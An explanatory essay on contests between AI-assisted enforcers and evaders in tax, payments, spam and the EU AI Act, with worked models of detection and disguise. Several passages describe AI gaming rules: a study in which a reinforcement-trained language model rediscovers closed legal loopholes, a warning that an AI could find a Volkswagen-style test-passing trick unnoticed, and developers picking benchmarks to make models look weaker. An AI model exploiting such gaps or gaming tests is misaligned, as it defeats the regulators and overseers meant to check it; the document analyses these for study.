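# Arms races between AI enforcers and AI evaders: who wins, and what happens to the rules

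## What the contest is and how to tell who is winning

Enforcement means finding and penalising breaches of rules. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a study for a US federal advisory body, defines it as detecting, investigating and prosecuting non-compliance. Private firms do similar work when they block a payment or a message. Tax authorities, stock exchanges, banks and email providers now do part of this work with artificial intelligence (AI), often using statistical models that pick suspicious cases out of millions of ordinary ones. Some of the people they watch also use AI, to escape detection or to find gaps in the rules. Each side's progress gives the other a reason to invest, which is why people often compare the contest to an arms race. The comparison raises the questions of which side tends to gain and whether the rules grow more complex along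 the way.

An enforcer is whoever applies a rule and looks for violations. An evader is whoever tries to benefit from forbidden or unwanted conduct without being penalized, either by hiding it or by using a gap in the rule.

### One cycle, from rule to redesign

The whole contest between enforcers and evaders played out in about ten years over a US tax break for land conservation. Congress lets owners who give up the right to develop their land deduct the value of that right from their taxable income. This arrangement, called a conservation easement, is meant to preserve land and buildings for future generations.

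The news organisation ProPublica described how promoters bought idle land, in one case a long-vacant golf course near a trailer park, and hired an appraiser willing to claim that it had a huge development value. They then sold shares in the deduction to wealthy investors, who wrote off four to six times what they had paid. At a top federal income tax rate of 37%, an investor who pays $1 and deducts $5 saves $1.85 in tax.

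In December 2016, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax authority, issued a notice that described the deals as a type, identified by an offer to investors of a deduction worth at least 2.5 times their stake. Anyone who took part had to file a disclosure form. *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, a law article, distinguishes detection, which is noticing odd cases, from recognition, which is knowing them as a type. It argues that the success of enforcement depends on how quickly agencies learn new patterns.

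The easement deals continued after they were recognized. According to figures the IRS (2020) sent to the Senate Finance Committee, partnerships claimed about $6 billion in easement deductions for 2016, $6.8 billion for 2017 and $9.2 billion for 2018. The number of appraisers involved rose from about 23 to 34. The figures come from forms that participants filed themselves, so they leave out undisclosed deals.

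Punishment came slowly. The IRS challenged $21 billion of deductions by 28,000 investors, while promoters' partnerships set aside as much as $1 million each to fight the agency in court. *New IRS Regulations For Conservation Easement Transactions*, by the law firm Williams Mullen (2023), reported that the US Tax Court struck down the IRS's 2016 notice in November 2022. The agency had to start again with a formal regulation.

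Congress changed the rule itself a month later. A partnership's gift now earns no deduction if its value exceeds 2.5 times what the partners put in, with exceptions for land held at least three years, for family partnerships and for certified historic buildings.

The regulation that followed, the IRS's *Syndicated Conservation Easement Transactions as Listed Transactions* (2024), covers the next form of the scheme, in which promoters have the partnership donate the land itself instead of an easement over it. The IRS treats such a deal as the same scheme if the other features match. Gifts of artwork are not covered for now, though the Treasury left open the option of listing them later. The IRS refused commenters' requests for enforcement figures, so the regulation doesn't show how common the new form was.

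Promoters can also use historic buildings, which Congress exempted from the 2022 law. The IRS's *Conservation easements*, a public guide from 2026, reports the same inflated values there too. In one case the Tax Court cut a $22.6 million deduction for speculative "air rights" to $900,000. Such cases take years to reach judgment, so they do not prove that promoters moved to historic buildings because of the law.

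In the easement cases it has decided, the Tax Court has allowed an average of about 6% of the claimed deduction. Two promoters received prison sentences of 25 and 23 years in 2024 and have appealed. Yet roughly 1,100 cases were still pending in August 2026, when the IRS announced a dedicated office for them (Bramwell 2026, *IRS to Open Office of Conservation Easements*).

Redesign means changing the form of a detected practice so that the enforcer must detect it again. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) builds an economic model around this step, in which a sanctioned firm can pay to modify its violation. In the easement case, appraisers, lawyers and lobbyists redesigned and resisted, and six years passed between the notice and the statute. AI could shorten the cycle for either side.

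### Evasion, avoidance and what "adaptive" means

Evasion is breaking a rule and hiding the breach, as the two convicted promoters did with backdated documents and false tax filings. Avoidance is arranging conduct so that it falls outside the rule's wording, even though the rule was meant to cover it. For example, a promoter who offers investors 2.4 times their stake generally stays outside the disclosure regulation, because the IRS set a fixed threshold of 2.5 times, though it also applies a looser test for "substantially similar" deals.

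A detector is a rule, statistical model or AI system that flags conduct as suspect. A flag on conduct that broke no rule is a false alarm. The base rate is the share of all cases that are real breaches. When it is very low, even an accurate detector can raise more false alarms than true ones.

Evaders who learn what a detector looks for will stop doing it, so a fixed detector becomes less useful over time. Enforcers adapt mostly by retraining. Investigators confirm or clear past cases, and engineers add the results to the data and refit the model. Enforcers can also move a threshold or audit more often. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026), a computer simulation, compares several kinds of regulator. One adjusts its threshold and audit rate when harm rises or when firms bunch close to the limit. Another learns by trial and error which of five moves to make: hold, tighten, relax, audit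 more or audit less. Outside a simulation, enforcers can retrain only as fast as they learn the outcomes of past cases. A cardholder may dispute a charge within weeks, but a tax dispute can last most of a decade.

An evader adapts by searching for conduct the detector misses. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) models a money launderer who watches which accounts the regulator freezes. The launderer takes the lowest suspicion score among the frozen accounts as an estimate of the threshold, then changes the pattern by using smaller transfers, different timing, other intermediaries, or fresh accounts. Each change hurts the launderer more the further it departs from the launderer's preferred plan. Real launderers see the freezes but not the scores, so they have to guess more than the launderer in the model does.

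### Four places where it happens

Mail providers such as Google and Microsoft try to block spam, unsolicited bulk mail that often advertises counterfeit goods or leads to fraud. Their filters classify each message on arrival, and users report some of what the filters miss.

Exchanges and regulators monitor markets for insider trading and for spoofing, which is misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. They learn of breaches when software finds a suspicious pattern in the order records or when another trader complains.

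Banks and card companies try to stop payments that the account holder never authorised or that a fraudster obtained by deceit. Their models detect some of these in progress, and customers report others later when they dispute a charge.

Tax authorities look for people and companies that pay less than the law requires, whether by hiding income or by using a tax relief for something it wasn't meant to cover. They often discover these breaches years later, through audits, compulsory disclosures and information from third parties such as employers.

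### Four measures of winning

Judging who is ahead requires several measures. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) divides the cost of online crime to society into victims' direct losses, indirect losses such as reduced trust in online banking, and the cost of defence. It counts criminals' revenue separately. These categories suggest four measures of the wider contest between enforcers and evaders: losses as a share of activity, the evader's profit per attempt, the burden on honest people, and total spending by both sides.

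Losses mean little unless compared with the activity they come from. Light Blue Touchpaper's *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), a blog post on the follow-up study, reports that payment fraud had doubled in seven years but fallen slightly as a proportion of payment value. Richard Clayton, who worked on both studies, summed this up as "so we're winning" in a slide reproduced in Schneier's *The Cost of Cybercrime*. Reported losses can also fall when actual losses don't. Anderson and colleagues suspected that part of the drop in British banks' losses after 2008 came from banks pushing liability onto merchants and cardholders, which takes those losses out of the banks' statistics.

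The evader's profit per attempt is a better guide to what will happen next, since people tend to give up a practice that no longer pays. In simple form it is

(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *F* − *c*

where *p* is the chance that the enforcer catches the attempt, *G* the gain if it succeeds, *F* the penalty and *c* the cost of trying. That cost includes the disguise cost, the profit an evader gives up to make a breach look innocent. In the easement case the IRS spent six years trying to raise *p* and *F*, and its commissioner told Congress in May 2022 that the volume of deals had barely slowed. Congress went for *G*. An investor who deducts five times a $1 stake comes out 85 cents ahead if nobody checks. At 2.5 times the federal tax saving is 92.5 cents, a loss of 7.5 cents even with no audit at all, although relief from state income tax can give some of that back.

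Enforcement burdens honest people in ways that enforcers' accounts seldom record. Anderson and colleagues include the inconvenience of missing an important message because a filter marked it as spam. In other fields, the burden may be a frozen account, an extra form or an abandoned lawful plan. Interested parties also exaggerate the burden. The president of the easement promoters' trade group predicted that the 2022 limit would discourage all land conservation. The Land Trust Alliance, whose 950 members administer traditional easements, had pressed for the crackdown and spent more than $2.5 million on lobbyists. Its position is better evidence, because discouraging all land conservation would have hurt its own members.

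The two sides together can spend far more than the sums at stake. Anderson and colleagues put the 2010 earnings of the botnet (a network of hijacked computers) behind a third of the world's spam at about $2.7 million, and worldwide spending on spam prevention at probably more than $1 billion. In a talk, Clayton (2020) put losses to purely online crime at about 10 cents a person and spending on defence at roughly $100 a person. These figures overstate the imbalance, because the same defences also protect against older frauds that have moved online, which cost tens of dollars a person. Losses would presumably also be higher without the defences. Anderson and colleagues still concluded that societies should spend less on antivirus software and firewalls and more on catching criminals.

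An invented example shows how the measures can diverge. A payment firm handles 10 million payments of $100 each a year, or $1 billion in total. In year one it spends $1 million on detection. In year two it buys a stronger AI detector and spends $2.5 million, while fraudsters use AI to make three times as many attempts. Each attempt costs the fraudsters $10 in both years, and nobody goes to prison.

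| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud attempts | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Successful attempts | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| Losses | $1.5 million (0.15%) | $1.0 million (0.10%) |
| Fraudsters' profit per attempt | $65 | about $7 |
| Honest payments blocked | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Spending by both sides | $1.2 million | $3.1 million |

Losses fall by a third and the profit on an attempt almost disappears, so the firm can fairly report success. But five times as many honest payments fail, and losses and spending together rise from $2.7 million to $4.1 million. Buying the detector was still reasonable, because the old one missed three attempts in four and would have let through $4.5 million against 60,000 attempts.

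### How far each side uses AI in 2026

Enforcers use AI widely, but the results are harder to see. Cohn's September article, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (2026), covers a report that found the IRS has hundreds of uses for AI and has not yet assessed the risks of some of them. The agency has also lost much of the staff who would act on what the software finds. Audit collections fell by $3.5 billion in fiscal 2025 as thousands of auditors and other employees left, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. Karanicolas described machine-learning tools that the US Securities and Exchange Commission uses to look for suspicious filings and insider trading.

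Most of what we know about evaders comes from the people who face them, since a successful evader has no reason to publish. In *The AI Arms Race in Payment Fraud* (Winokur Munk, June 2026), payment specialists described where banks were falling short against AI-driven crime. Their testimony is evidence that criminals use AI, but it doesn't measure how much they gain from it.

AI is also affecting how officials write the rules. *IRS blitzed with AI-generated comments on proposed tax rules* (Cohn, 2026) reported in July that the IRS and the Treasury were receiving an overwhelming number of public comments, many of them AI-generated. Commenting is lawful, and the senders need not be evaders. But officials have to deal with significant comments before they can finish a regulation, and that takes time even when there are few. The easement regulation drew 26 comments and took 22 months from proposal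 to final text.

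## The case that evaders win

The case for the evaders rests on four advantages. The enforcer has to commit to a rule or detector before evaders choose their conduct. The enforcer also has to close every gap, because evaders need only one. Evaders can test a detector cheaply, for example by sending a small payment to see whether it goes through. Evaders who find a lawful gap usually keep what they earned from it, because new rules normally apply only to later conduct.

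In *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), the American security technologist Bruce Schneier applies this reasoning to law and AI. He defines a hack as a use of a system that its rules allow but its designers neither intended nor foresaw, which is much like avoidance. He treats the US tax code as software. Some of its errors help nobody, such as a slip in the 2017 tax law that left bereaved military families with surprise bills of $10,000 or more. Others can be exploited. The "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich" used subsidiaries in Ireland and the Netherlands to shift corporate profits to places with little or no tax. Thousands of tax lawyers and accountants already search the code for such loopholes, and Schneier doubts that better drafting can remove them all, because "systems will always have ambiguities or inconsistencies, and they will always be exploitable."

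In 2021 Schneier argued that computers, and AI above all, change the search for loopholes in speed, scale and scope. *Will AI Hack Our Democracy?* (Schneier, 2023) added sophistication. Speed means a search that takes people months could take seconds. Scale means many people can use a discovery at once. For example, a free service that automated appeals against parking tickets had already helped overturn hundreds of thousands of them in cities such as London and New York. Scope means institutions are handing more decisions to AI, on bail, loans or public benefits, so a hack of one system affects more people. On sophistication, the 2021 essay had already predicted that AI would try kinds of solutions that people never consider. Legislatures can take years to close a loophole, and Schneier wrote that "we simply can't patch the tax code that quickly."

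He also warned that an AI system could find a hack without anyone asking for one. Volkswagen's engineers programmed cars to reduce their emissions only during official tests. An AI system told to maximise performance while passing the test might find the same trick, and its owners might never notice.

### The forecast against the record

Schneier guessed in 2021 that AI would routinely beat people at hacking within a decade, and his forecast came true early. The one automated entrant in a 2016 hacking contest had finished last against human teams, but by October 2025, Schneier, Adkins and Evron had written in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that AI agents "now rival and sometimes surpass even elite human hackers". Schneier had also expected fake commenters to break the process by which US agencies consult the public on new rules. The flood of AI-generated comments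 sent to the IRS in 2026 partly fits that forecast, though the process still works and the senders may be real people.

The central forecast, that AI would find large numbers of gaps in the law, is so far supported mainly by experiments. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) simulated 32 real sets of rules, including those on US drug patents and airline tickets, but left out the amendments that had later closed known loopholes. They then trained a language model by reinforcement learning. The model wrote plans, a simulator scored the results, and the training made high-scoring kinds of plans more likely. Nobody told the model to look for loopholes, but it rediscovered 61% of those that the amendments had closed. Before this training, the same number of plans from the model covered 54%, so the model already had most of this ability.

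Each time a plan exploited a loophole, the researchers added a rule against it. They continued this for 100 rounds in five of the simulations. The model's best scores mostly came early, but it kept finding loopholes to the end. Some later plans used the old trick, adapted to the wording of the new rule. Multiplying the penalties by 20 delayed the first discovery but had little effect on the total.

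These loopholes were publicly documented, so the model may have seen them in its original training data. The simulation also removed the ambiguity of legal language, which Schneier had expected to hold AI back and to mean "full employment for tax lawyers" for the foreseeable future. The model read the rules in ordinary English, but a second AI system decided what each plan would achieve, so a plan that succeeded in the simulation could still fail in front of a judge.

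An earlier test gave much weaker results. For *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025), lawyers planted subtle flaws in existing legislation, for instance by narrowing a definition so that conduct most people would expect to be illegal fell outside the law. The best of six models found 10% of the flaws, with a margin of error of more than 10 percentage points. The models date from the first half of 2025, so the result is a historical baseline. For tax law, *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025) assembles 36 known US tax-minimisation strategies as test material.

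Even a success rate of 10% can help an evader more than an enforcer. Suppose a law has 20 gaps and a model has a 10% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. An evader who runs the model once has an 88% chance of finding at least one gap. If the enforcer runs the same model first, it finds and closes two gaps on average, and the evader still has an 85% chance of finding one of the rest. But this assumes that separate runs find different gaps. If both sides' models find the same ones, an enforcer who goes first closes the gaps the evader would have found.

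Schneier himself hopes that legislators, journalists or watchdogs will use AI to search bills for loopholes before they become law, and he concludes that "defense will prevail in the end". But he adds that publicizing a loophole doesn't guarantee it will be fixed. His argument for the evaders is therefore strongest for existing laws, and for the years before legislators adopt such checks.

### Moving second, in mathematical form

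In 2004, computer scientists turned the evader's second move into a formal game. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled a spam filter and a spammer who each know everything relevant about the other. Let *W*(*x*, *x*′) be the cost of changing message *x* into message *x*′, and Δ*U* the spammer's gain from getting a message past the filter. The spammer looks for the cheapest *x*′ that the filter will accept and makes the change only if

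*W*(*x*, *x*′) < Δ*U*

Otherwise the message goes out unchanged. A spammer won't edit an advertisement so heavily that it no longer sells the product.

Their experiments used a naive Bayes filter, then the standard choice. It scores each word by comparing how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail, then adds up the scores, so a spammer can outweigh suspicious words by adding innocent ones. The researchers gave each delivered message a value of 20 and subtracted 1 for each added word, so the spammer could add up to 20 words without a net loss. Their main test set held 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The filter missed 94 of the spam messages before the spammer altered them and all 481 afterwards.

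The researchers then built a filter that anticipated the tampering. For each incoming message, it also estimated the chance that a spammer had produced it by disguising a more suspicious one. This filter missed only 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones. When the spammer swapped words for synonyms, it missed 164, while the ordinary filter missed 408.

Foresight thus removed most of the evader's advantage, as long as the filter's designers knew what the spammer could do and at what cost. When the researchers let both sides keep adapting, the filter with foresight beat the ordinary one in every round, but the game never settled. The innocent words that spammers added became signs of spam once the filter had learned from the tampered messages. Spammers then stopped using those words until they looked innocent again, and the cycle repeated, so the filter's performance swung between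 two levels.

Real evaders rarely know a detector in such detail, but they may not need to. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption of perfect knowledge. They gave efficient methods for learning enough about a simple type of filter to defeat it, and demonstrated them on spam data. Published defences for AI systems have also often failed against attackers who adapted to them.

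### What foresight costs honest people

If evaders win because they move second, an enforcer who predicts their move should be able to cancel the advantage. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives a general model of this. An enforcer publishes a test, and people change what the test measures if the result is worth the effort or expense. The enforcer tries to judge them as they were before the change. In the paper's example, a school learns that the number of books in a family's home predicts a child's success. If it uses that number for admissions, parents can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

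The same reasoning applies to a detector that gives each person a suspicion score. Suppose that people who score above 30 really have broken the rule and the rest have not, and that the enforcer flags every score above 30. Lowering a score costs $50 a point, and a flag costs the person $400. A person will then pay for up to eight points, since 8 × $50 = $400. Everyone from 31 to 38 moves down to 30 and escapes. (This assumes that people who would exactly break even make the move. Hardt and colleagues assume that they stay put, which matters only for people right at the limit.)

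An enforcer who foresees this can move the line down by the same eight points:

new line = 30 − $400 ÷ $50 = 22

Now only people with an original score of 30 or less can reach safety with an effort worth making. The detector again separates people at 30, as the enforcer wanted. This answers the claim that whoever moves first must lose. But honest people with original scores between 22 and 30 now have to work to look more innocent than they are.

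| Original score | Line at 30 | Line at 22 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (honest) | passes, pays nothing | passes, pays nothing |
| 25 (honest) | passes, pays nothing | moves to 22, pays $150 |
| 30 (honest) | passes, pays nothing | moves to 22, pays $400 |
| 35 (broke the rule) | moves to 30, pays $250, escapes | flagged, loses $400 |
| 40 (broke the rule) | flagged, loses $400 | flagged, loses $400 |

Suppose there is one person at each whole-number score. When the line is at 30, the eight rule-breakers who score 31 to 38 spend a total of $1,800 on disguise. When the line is at 22, the eight honest people who score 23 to 30 spend the same total, which might go toward collecting extra documents or splitting up a lawful transaction that looks odd.

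The enforcer also has to know the cost of disguise and the cost of a flag. If AI halves the cost of disguise to $25 a point, a line at 22 again lets through everyone up to 38. The enforcer has to lower it to 14, and the honest person at 25 now pays $275. At $10 a point, the line would have to be at minus 10, so if scores start at zero, no line can separate the two groups. Making a flag more costly doesn't help, because people will then pay more to avoid one. Cheap disguise is therefore the evaders' strongest point in this model, and much depends on what disguise costs in practice.

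A single score keeps the arithmetic simple, but a real detector may weigh hundreds of features. Hardt and colleagues showed that the enforcer can still compute a nearly ideal test efficiently when the difficulty of changing those features has a simple structure, as it does when parents buy books. Without that structure, even a close approximation is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method exists unless P equals NP, an open question. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) likewise describes the search for the best test as intractable. These results give evaders only limited support, because approximate methods can still work in practice. Dalvi and colleagues found that the spammer's search for the easiest disguise is also NP-hard, yet an approximate method took about half a second per message or less. Enforcers can approximate too. On data about fake reviews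 from a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues' method beat a standard classifier even when people gamed the test only a little and the enforcer had only a rough estimate of how hard it was for them to do so.

The burden on honest people is harder to remove. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) studies the reverse of the example, in which people such as loan applicants try to raise a score to be accepted. It defines the social burden as the average cost deserving people would have to bear to pass. It proves that, under broad assumptions about costs, any test that is more accurate than the ordinary one after people adapt also imposes a higher burden. The most accurate test imposes the highest burden of any that an enforcer would have reason to choose.

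The burden also falls more heavily on groups whose deserving members score lower on the test or find it harder to improve their scores, and the difference grows as the enforcer raises the passing score. Milli and colleagues illustrated this with 301,536 US credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so a higher bar would burden them more. The scores were real, but the researchers assumed how hard it is to raise one, so the exercise indicates who would bear more of the burden but doesn't measure its size.

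Milli and colleagues recommend a compromise between the two extremes. In the example above, a line at 26 would let rule-breakers up to 34 escape, but the honest person at 25 would pay nothing and the one at 30 would pay $200 instead of $400. An enforcer who moves first can therefore choose how to balance evasion against the cost to honest people, but can't bring both to zero while disguise remains possible.

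### Gaps in the EU AI Act

When legislators write a threshold or a definition into a statute, firms can see what would put them outside it. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) examined the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, as an attacker would. They looked for "avoision", an existing term for conduct on the border between avoidance and evasion, which they limited to conduct that complies with the letter of the Act, defeats its intent and benefits the firm. They cite estimates that compliance can cost as much as €400,000 for some systems. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue. Gaps in the wording are attractive because they offer firms a way to avoid high compliance costs without openly breaking the Act and risking high fines.

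One paper sorts the possible strategies for avoiding the EU's AI Act into three tiers. In the first, a firm tries to stay outside the Act's scope. The Act covers AI systems from other countries if their output is used in the EU. A firm could send the output to an employee outside the EU, who makes the final decision about a European customer, and then argue that a human decision, not AI output, reached the EU. The risk to the customer might hardly change, because people tend to rely too much on AI advice. The drafters foresaw part of this problem, and the Act's preamble extends the law to output intended for use in the EU.

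In the second tier, the firm accepts that the Act applies but claims an exemption. The Act exempts open-source models from some duties because lawmakers expected such models to contribute to research and innovation. A firm could release a model under a free licence but withhold documentation, or release one that is too expensive for most others to run. Yew and colleagues compare the use of exemptions to Japan's whaling, which killed about 330 whales a year under an exception for scientific research.

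In the third tier, the firm tries to qualify for a category with lighter duties. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. A developer could train a model above that threshold and then use it to produce a smaller model below the threshold, a technique called distillation. The smaller model can perform nearly as well on some tests. Regulators can also classify a model by its capabilities, but developers might then choose benchmarks that make it look weaker.

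Yew and colleagues present these strategies as hypotheses. In 2025 they found little documented use of them, and no court had yet interpreted the Act. Judges may reject some of the arguments, as US courts did when companies accused of patent infringement tried to pass off commercial work as experimental use. Yew and colleagues suggest that lawmakers clarify that adding a layer of human review or conventional software doesn't take an AI system outside the Act. They also mention a more drastic proposal to extend the Act to software in general. That would cover AI that firms present as conventional software, but it would also cover a great deal of ordinary software.

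## The case that enforcers win

The evader's main advantage is moving second, after the enforcer has settled on a rule or a detector. But breaking a rule often leaves a record, and the enforcer then gets to move second. Tax authorities, for example, can examine a false return for years, using tools that didn't exist when it was filed. The evader has to get past those later tools too, without knowing what they will be able to detect.

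Enforcers also have legal powers that evaders lack. They can collect and compare records from thousands of people and firms, while each evader sees little beyond its own. They can change what people have to report, and they can compel people to produce documents and explain them. Enforcers could keep these advantages even if both sides used the same AI model.

### Comparing records

Suppose a café owner takes £90,000 a year by card and declares sales of £60,000. Plenty of cafés take £60,000, so even an excellent model might find nothing wrong with the return. But if the card processor reports £90,000 to the tax authority, the authority can find the gap by comparing the two figures. Using AI to write a more convincing return wouldn't change what the processor reports.

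HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, already gets card sales and bank interest data by sending notices to the firms that hold them. It plans to add a standing duty to report, starting no earlier than the 2027–28 tax year. HMRC also wants to make records easier to match. When it has a clue to an unknown taxpayer's identity, it can currently require a business to supply only the person's name, last known address and date of birth. Draft legislation that HMRC (2026) explained in July would also let it ask for identifiers such as an email address or a National Insurance number.

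Comparison works only where someone else keeps an accurate record. LITRG, a British group that represents taxpayers on low incomes, warned that third parties will sometimes send HMRC incorrect data, so a mismatch may be the bank's mistake rather than the taxpayer's. The café owner can also ask customers for cash, or declare the full £90,000 and invent £30,000 of expenses. Pooled data therefore pushes evasion toward the parts of a return that nobody else reports. It can also reveal intermediaries that many evaders share, such as the few banks that once handled payments for most spam-advertised goods.

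### Searching old records again

An enforcer that keeps its records gets more than one chance to find a breach. Suppose it searches them once a year, and each search has an independent 10% chance of finding a particular breach. The chance that six searches all miss it is 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or about 53%. The chance that at least one finds it is

1 − 0.9<sup>6</sup> ≈ 47%

This greatly changes the evader's calculation. The figures here ignore the cost of trying and assume that an evader who is caught loses the gain and pays a penalty. With a 10% chance of detection, evasion is profitable on average unless the penalty is at least nine times the gain. With a 47% chance, a penalty of about 1.1 times the gain is enough to make it unprofitable. In practice the deterrent is somewhat weaker, because people tend to care less about a penalty that may come six years later.

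Repeated searches would find more breaches as models improved. If the chance of detection rose by five percentage points a year, from 10% in the first search to 35% in the sixth, the enforcer would find 79% of breaches by the end.

But the assumption of independence favors the enforcer, because running the same model on the same data usually misses the same breaches. Suppose half of all breaches leave no trace in the records and each search has a 20% chance of finding any of the others. The first search still finds 10% of the total, but six searches find only 37%. To find more, the enforcer needs something new, such as a different model, records from another source, or confirmed cases that show what to look for. Repeated searches also produce more false alarms. If each independent search wrongly flags 1% of honest people, six searches flag nearly 6% of them at least once.

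Limitation periods reduce the number of searches an enforcer can make. Three searches that each have a 10% chance of detecting evasion give a 27% chance overall, compared with 47% for six. The IRS generally has three years after a return is filed to assess more tax, or six if the taxpayer left out more than a quarter of the income stated on the return. There is no limit for fraud, so the IRS keeps its advantage against the worst conduct, but it then has to prove fraud, which is harder than proving that a figure is wrong. In the UK, HMRC currently can't issue an information notice about a dead person's taxes more than four years after the death. The July draft would let a tribunal approve later notices.

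Deletion has a similar effect. If a firm deletes its records after two years and the enforcer has no copy, two searches give only a 19% chance. Some lawful services hold few records in the first place. Recap, which makes tax software for cryptocurrency owners, says it built its product so that there is nothing to hand over, partly because lists of people's holdings could put them in physical danger. Recap has a commercial interest in this argument, but the design would hinder an enforcer whatever the motive.

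Searching old records helps against evasion, which was illegal from the start. However good the model, such searches do much less against avoidance, because new rules normally don't apply to past gains.

### What third-party reporting achieves

The enforcer's best-measured advantage is third-party reporting, which is much older than modern AI. Someone other than the taxpayer, such as an employer or a bank, tells the tax authority what the taxpayer received. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied its effect in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, using a large experiment in Denmark. The sample contained 42,784 taxpayers, according to *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The next year, it randomly chose people from both halves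 and sent them letters threatening an audit.

The auditors found that the evasion rate was well under 1% for income that third parties had reported and around 40% for income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties reported most Danish income, so overall evasion was low. Past audits and threatening letters led people to declare more self-reported income but had no effect on third-party-reported income, where there was little left to correct. Kleven and colleagues concluded that Danes pay their taxes mainly because cheating is difficult, and less because they are unwilling to cheat.

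The experiment randomised the audits and the letters, but not the third-party reporting. A waiter's tips differ from a clerk's salary in more ways than who reports them, so the difference between the two rates may not be due to reporting alone. Auditors also find some kinds of evasion more easily than others, and may have missed cash that left no record. Still, the difference is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain most of it.

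American figures show the same pattern. According to Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, US taxpayers report wages with 99% accuracy. For income with little or no third-party reporting, such as some business, farm and rental income, the misreporting rate is about 55%. At that rate, a group of landlords who should declare $100,000 between them would declare about $45,000. Employers also withhold tax from wages, and the IRS (2024) found that reporting improves compliance and withholding improves it further, so the 99% reflects both.

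These rates depend largely on audits for tax years 2014 to 2016, before generative AI was available to either side. They also depend on how the IRS adjusts for what its auditors miss. In July 2025 the IRS told the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, that it was working with an outside group on a new way to estimate undetected breaches.

AI probably helps evaders less here than elsewhere. It can produce fake receipts and invoices cheaply, which may help someone claim false expenses, but it can't withdraw an employer's report. To hide wages, a worker would need the employer's cooperation, and both would be taking a risk.

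### Inspecting the software behind a tax return

The UK is preparing to extend its power to compel evidence to cover the software that calculates people's tax. Third-party software submitted around 90% of UK tax returns in 2024–25, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Tax Authority Sets Plans for Enhancing Tax Software Standards* (2026). Under HMRC's *How to do a compliance check* guidance, officers can already examine business records on tills, tablets and some phones. But a figure in a return may now come from an online service, and there may be no document explaining how the service calculated it.

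Section 114 of the Finance Act 2008 lets officers inspect "any computer and any associated apparatus or material" connected with a relevant document. A draft clause HMRC published in July 2026 replaces those words with "anything". It also covers things "where information of any description is to be found", and lets HMRC require reasonable help from whoever created or developed them. HMRC's explanatory note lists software logic, code, metadata and transaction logs among the things the clause is meant to cover.

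Suppose a landlord's return contains an unusually large deduction calculated by an accounting program. HMRC could first use its existing powers to require the records behind the deduction. The amended section would then let an officer examine how the program reached that figure and ask its developer for help. The clause gives HMRC no separate power to demand information. Existing safeguards would still apply, including rules on confidentiality and, where the law provides for them, tribunal approval and rights of appeal.

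Press reports in November went further, suggesting that HMRC might ask for people's chatbot conversations. As International Business Times UK's *UK HMRC Could Ask AI Platforms to Hand Over Taxpayer's Tax Chat* (2026) pointed out, the draft doesn't mention AI or give HMRC unrestricted access to chats. But its word "anything" seems broad enough to include a chat in which someone worked out a deduction. HMRC would still have to show that it reasonably needed the information to check that person's tax. That would be difficult to show for a complete chat history.

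The change was not yet law in early December 2026. The consultation closed on 7 September, and Ingham's *HMRC to gain powers to inspect software behind tax calculations* (2026) reported that the government expected the change to take effect in 2027. *Government publishes draft Finance Bill legislation* (2026), from ICAEW, the English accountants' professional body, gives the start date as the day the Finance Bill 2026–27 receives Royal Assent, the final step in becoming law.

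If chats do fall within the power, they could help HMRC prove intent, which is normally hard. A wrong figure may be an honest mistake, but a request to a chatbot for ways to hide rental income is strong evidence that it was deliberate. Careful evaders would avoid leaving that evidence. They could run a downloadable model on their own computer and delete the conversation, so the power would probably catch careless people more often than professional promoters.

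HMRC also plans stricter standards for the accuracy and fraud prevention of tax software. This early form of automated compliance could stop some errors before anyone files a return.

### Finding a gap and closing it

Enforcers could also use AI to search for gaps before evaders do. Schneier hopes legislators will do this with their bills, and researchers have proposed a similar search of tax law, called Shelter Check. A bank can likewise attack its own fraud detector before using it.

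But finding a gap does little good until someone closes it. An enforcer can often do that alone when the gap is in its own detector. A bank that finds such a gap can retrain its model without asking a legislature, though it needs staff and has to check that the new version doesn't block honest customers.

A gap in the law is harder to close than a software flaw in some ways and easier in others. A software maintainer can usually fix a flaw without a vote, and few people lobby to keep a bug. Changing a statute takes a majority, and those who profit from a loophole may fight for it. The IRS knew about the conservation easement deals for six years before Congress limited the deduction. But a new statute binds everyone from the day it takes effect, while a software patch protects only those who install it. A computer also runs code as written, whereas judges can read a tax law in light of its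 purpose and refuse a result that the words seem to allow, so they sometimes close a gap before legislators act.

Closing one gap may also leave similar ones open. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, the model was still finding loopholes after 100 rounds of new rules. A government would have to search for loopholes again after each amendment, then amend the rules again. AI makes the search easy, but amending the rules is usually still hard.

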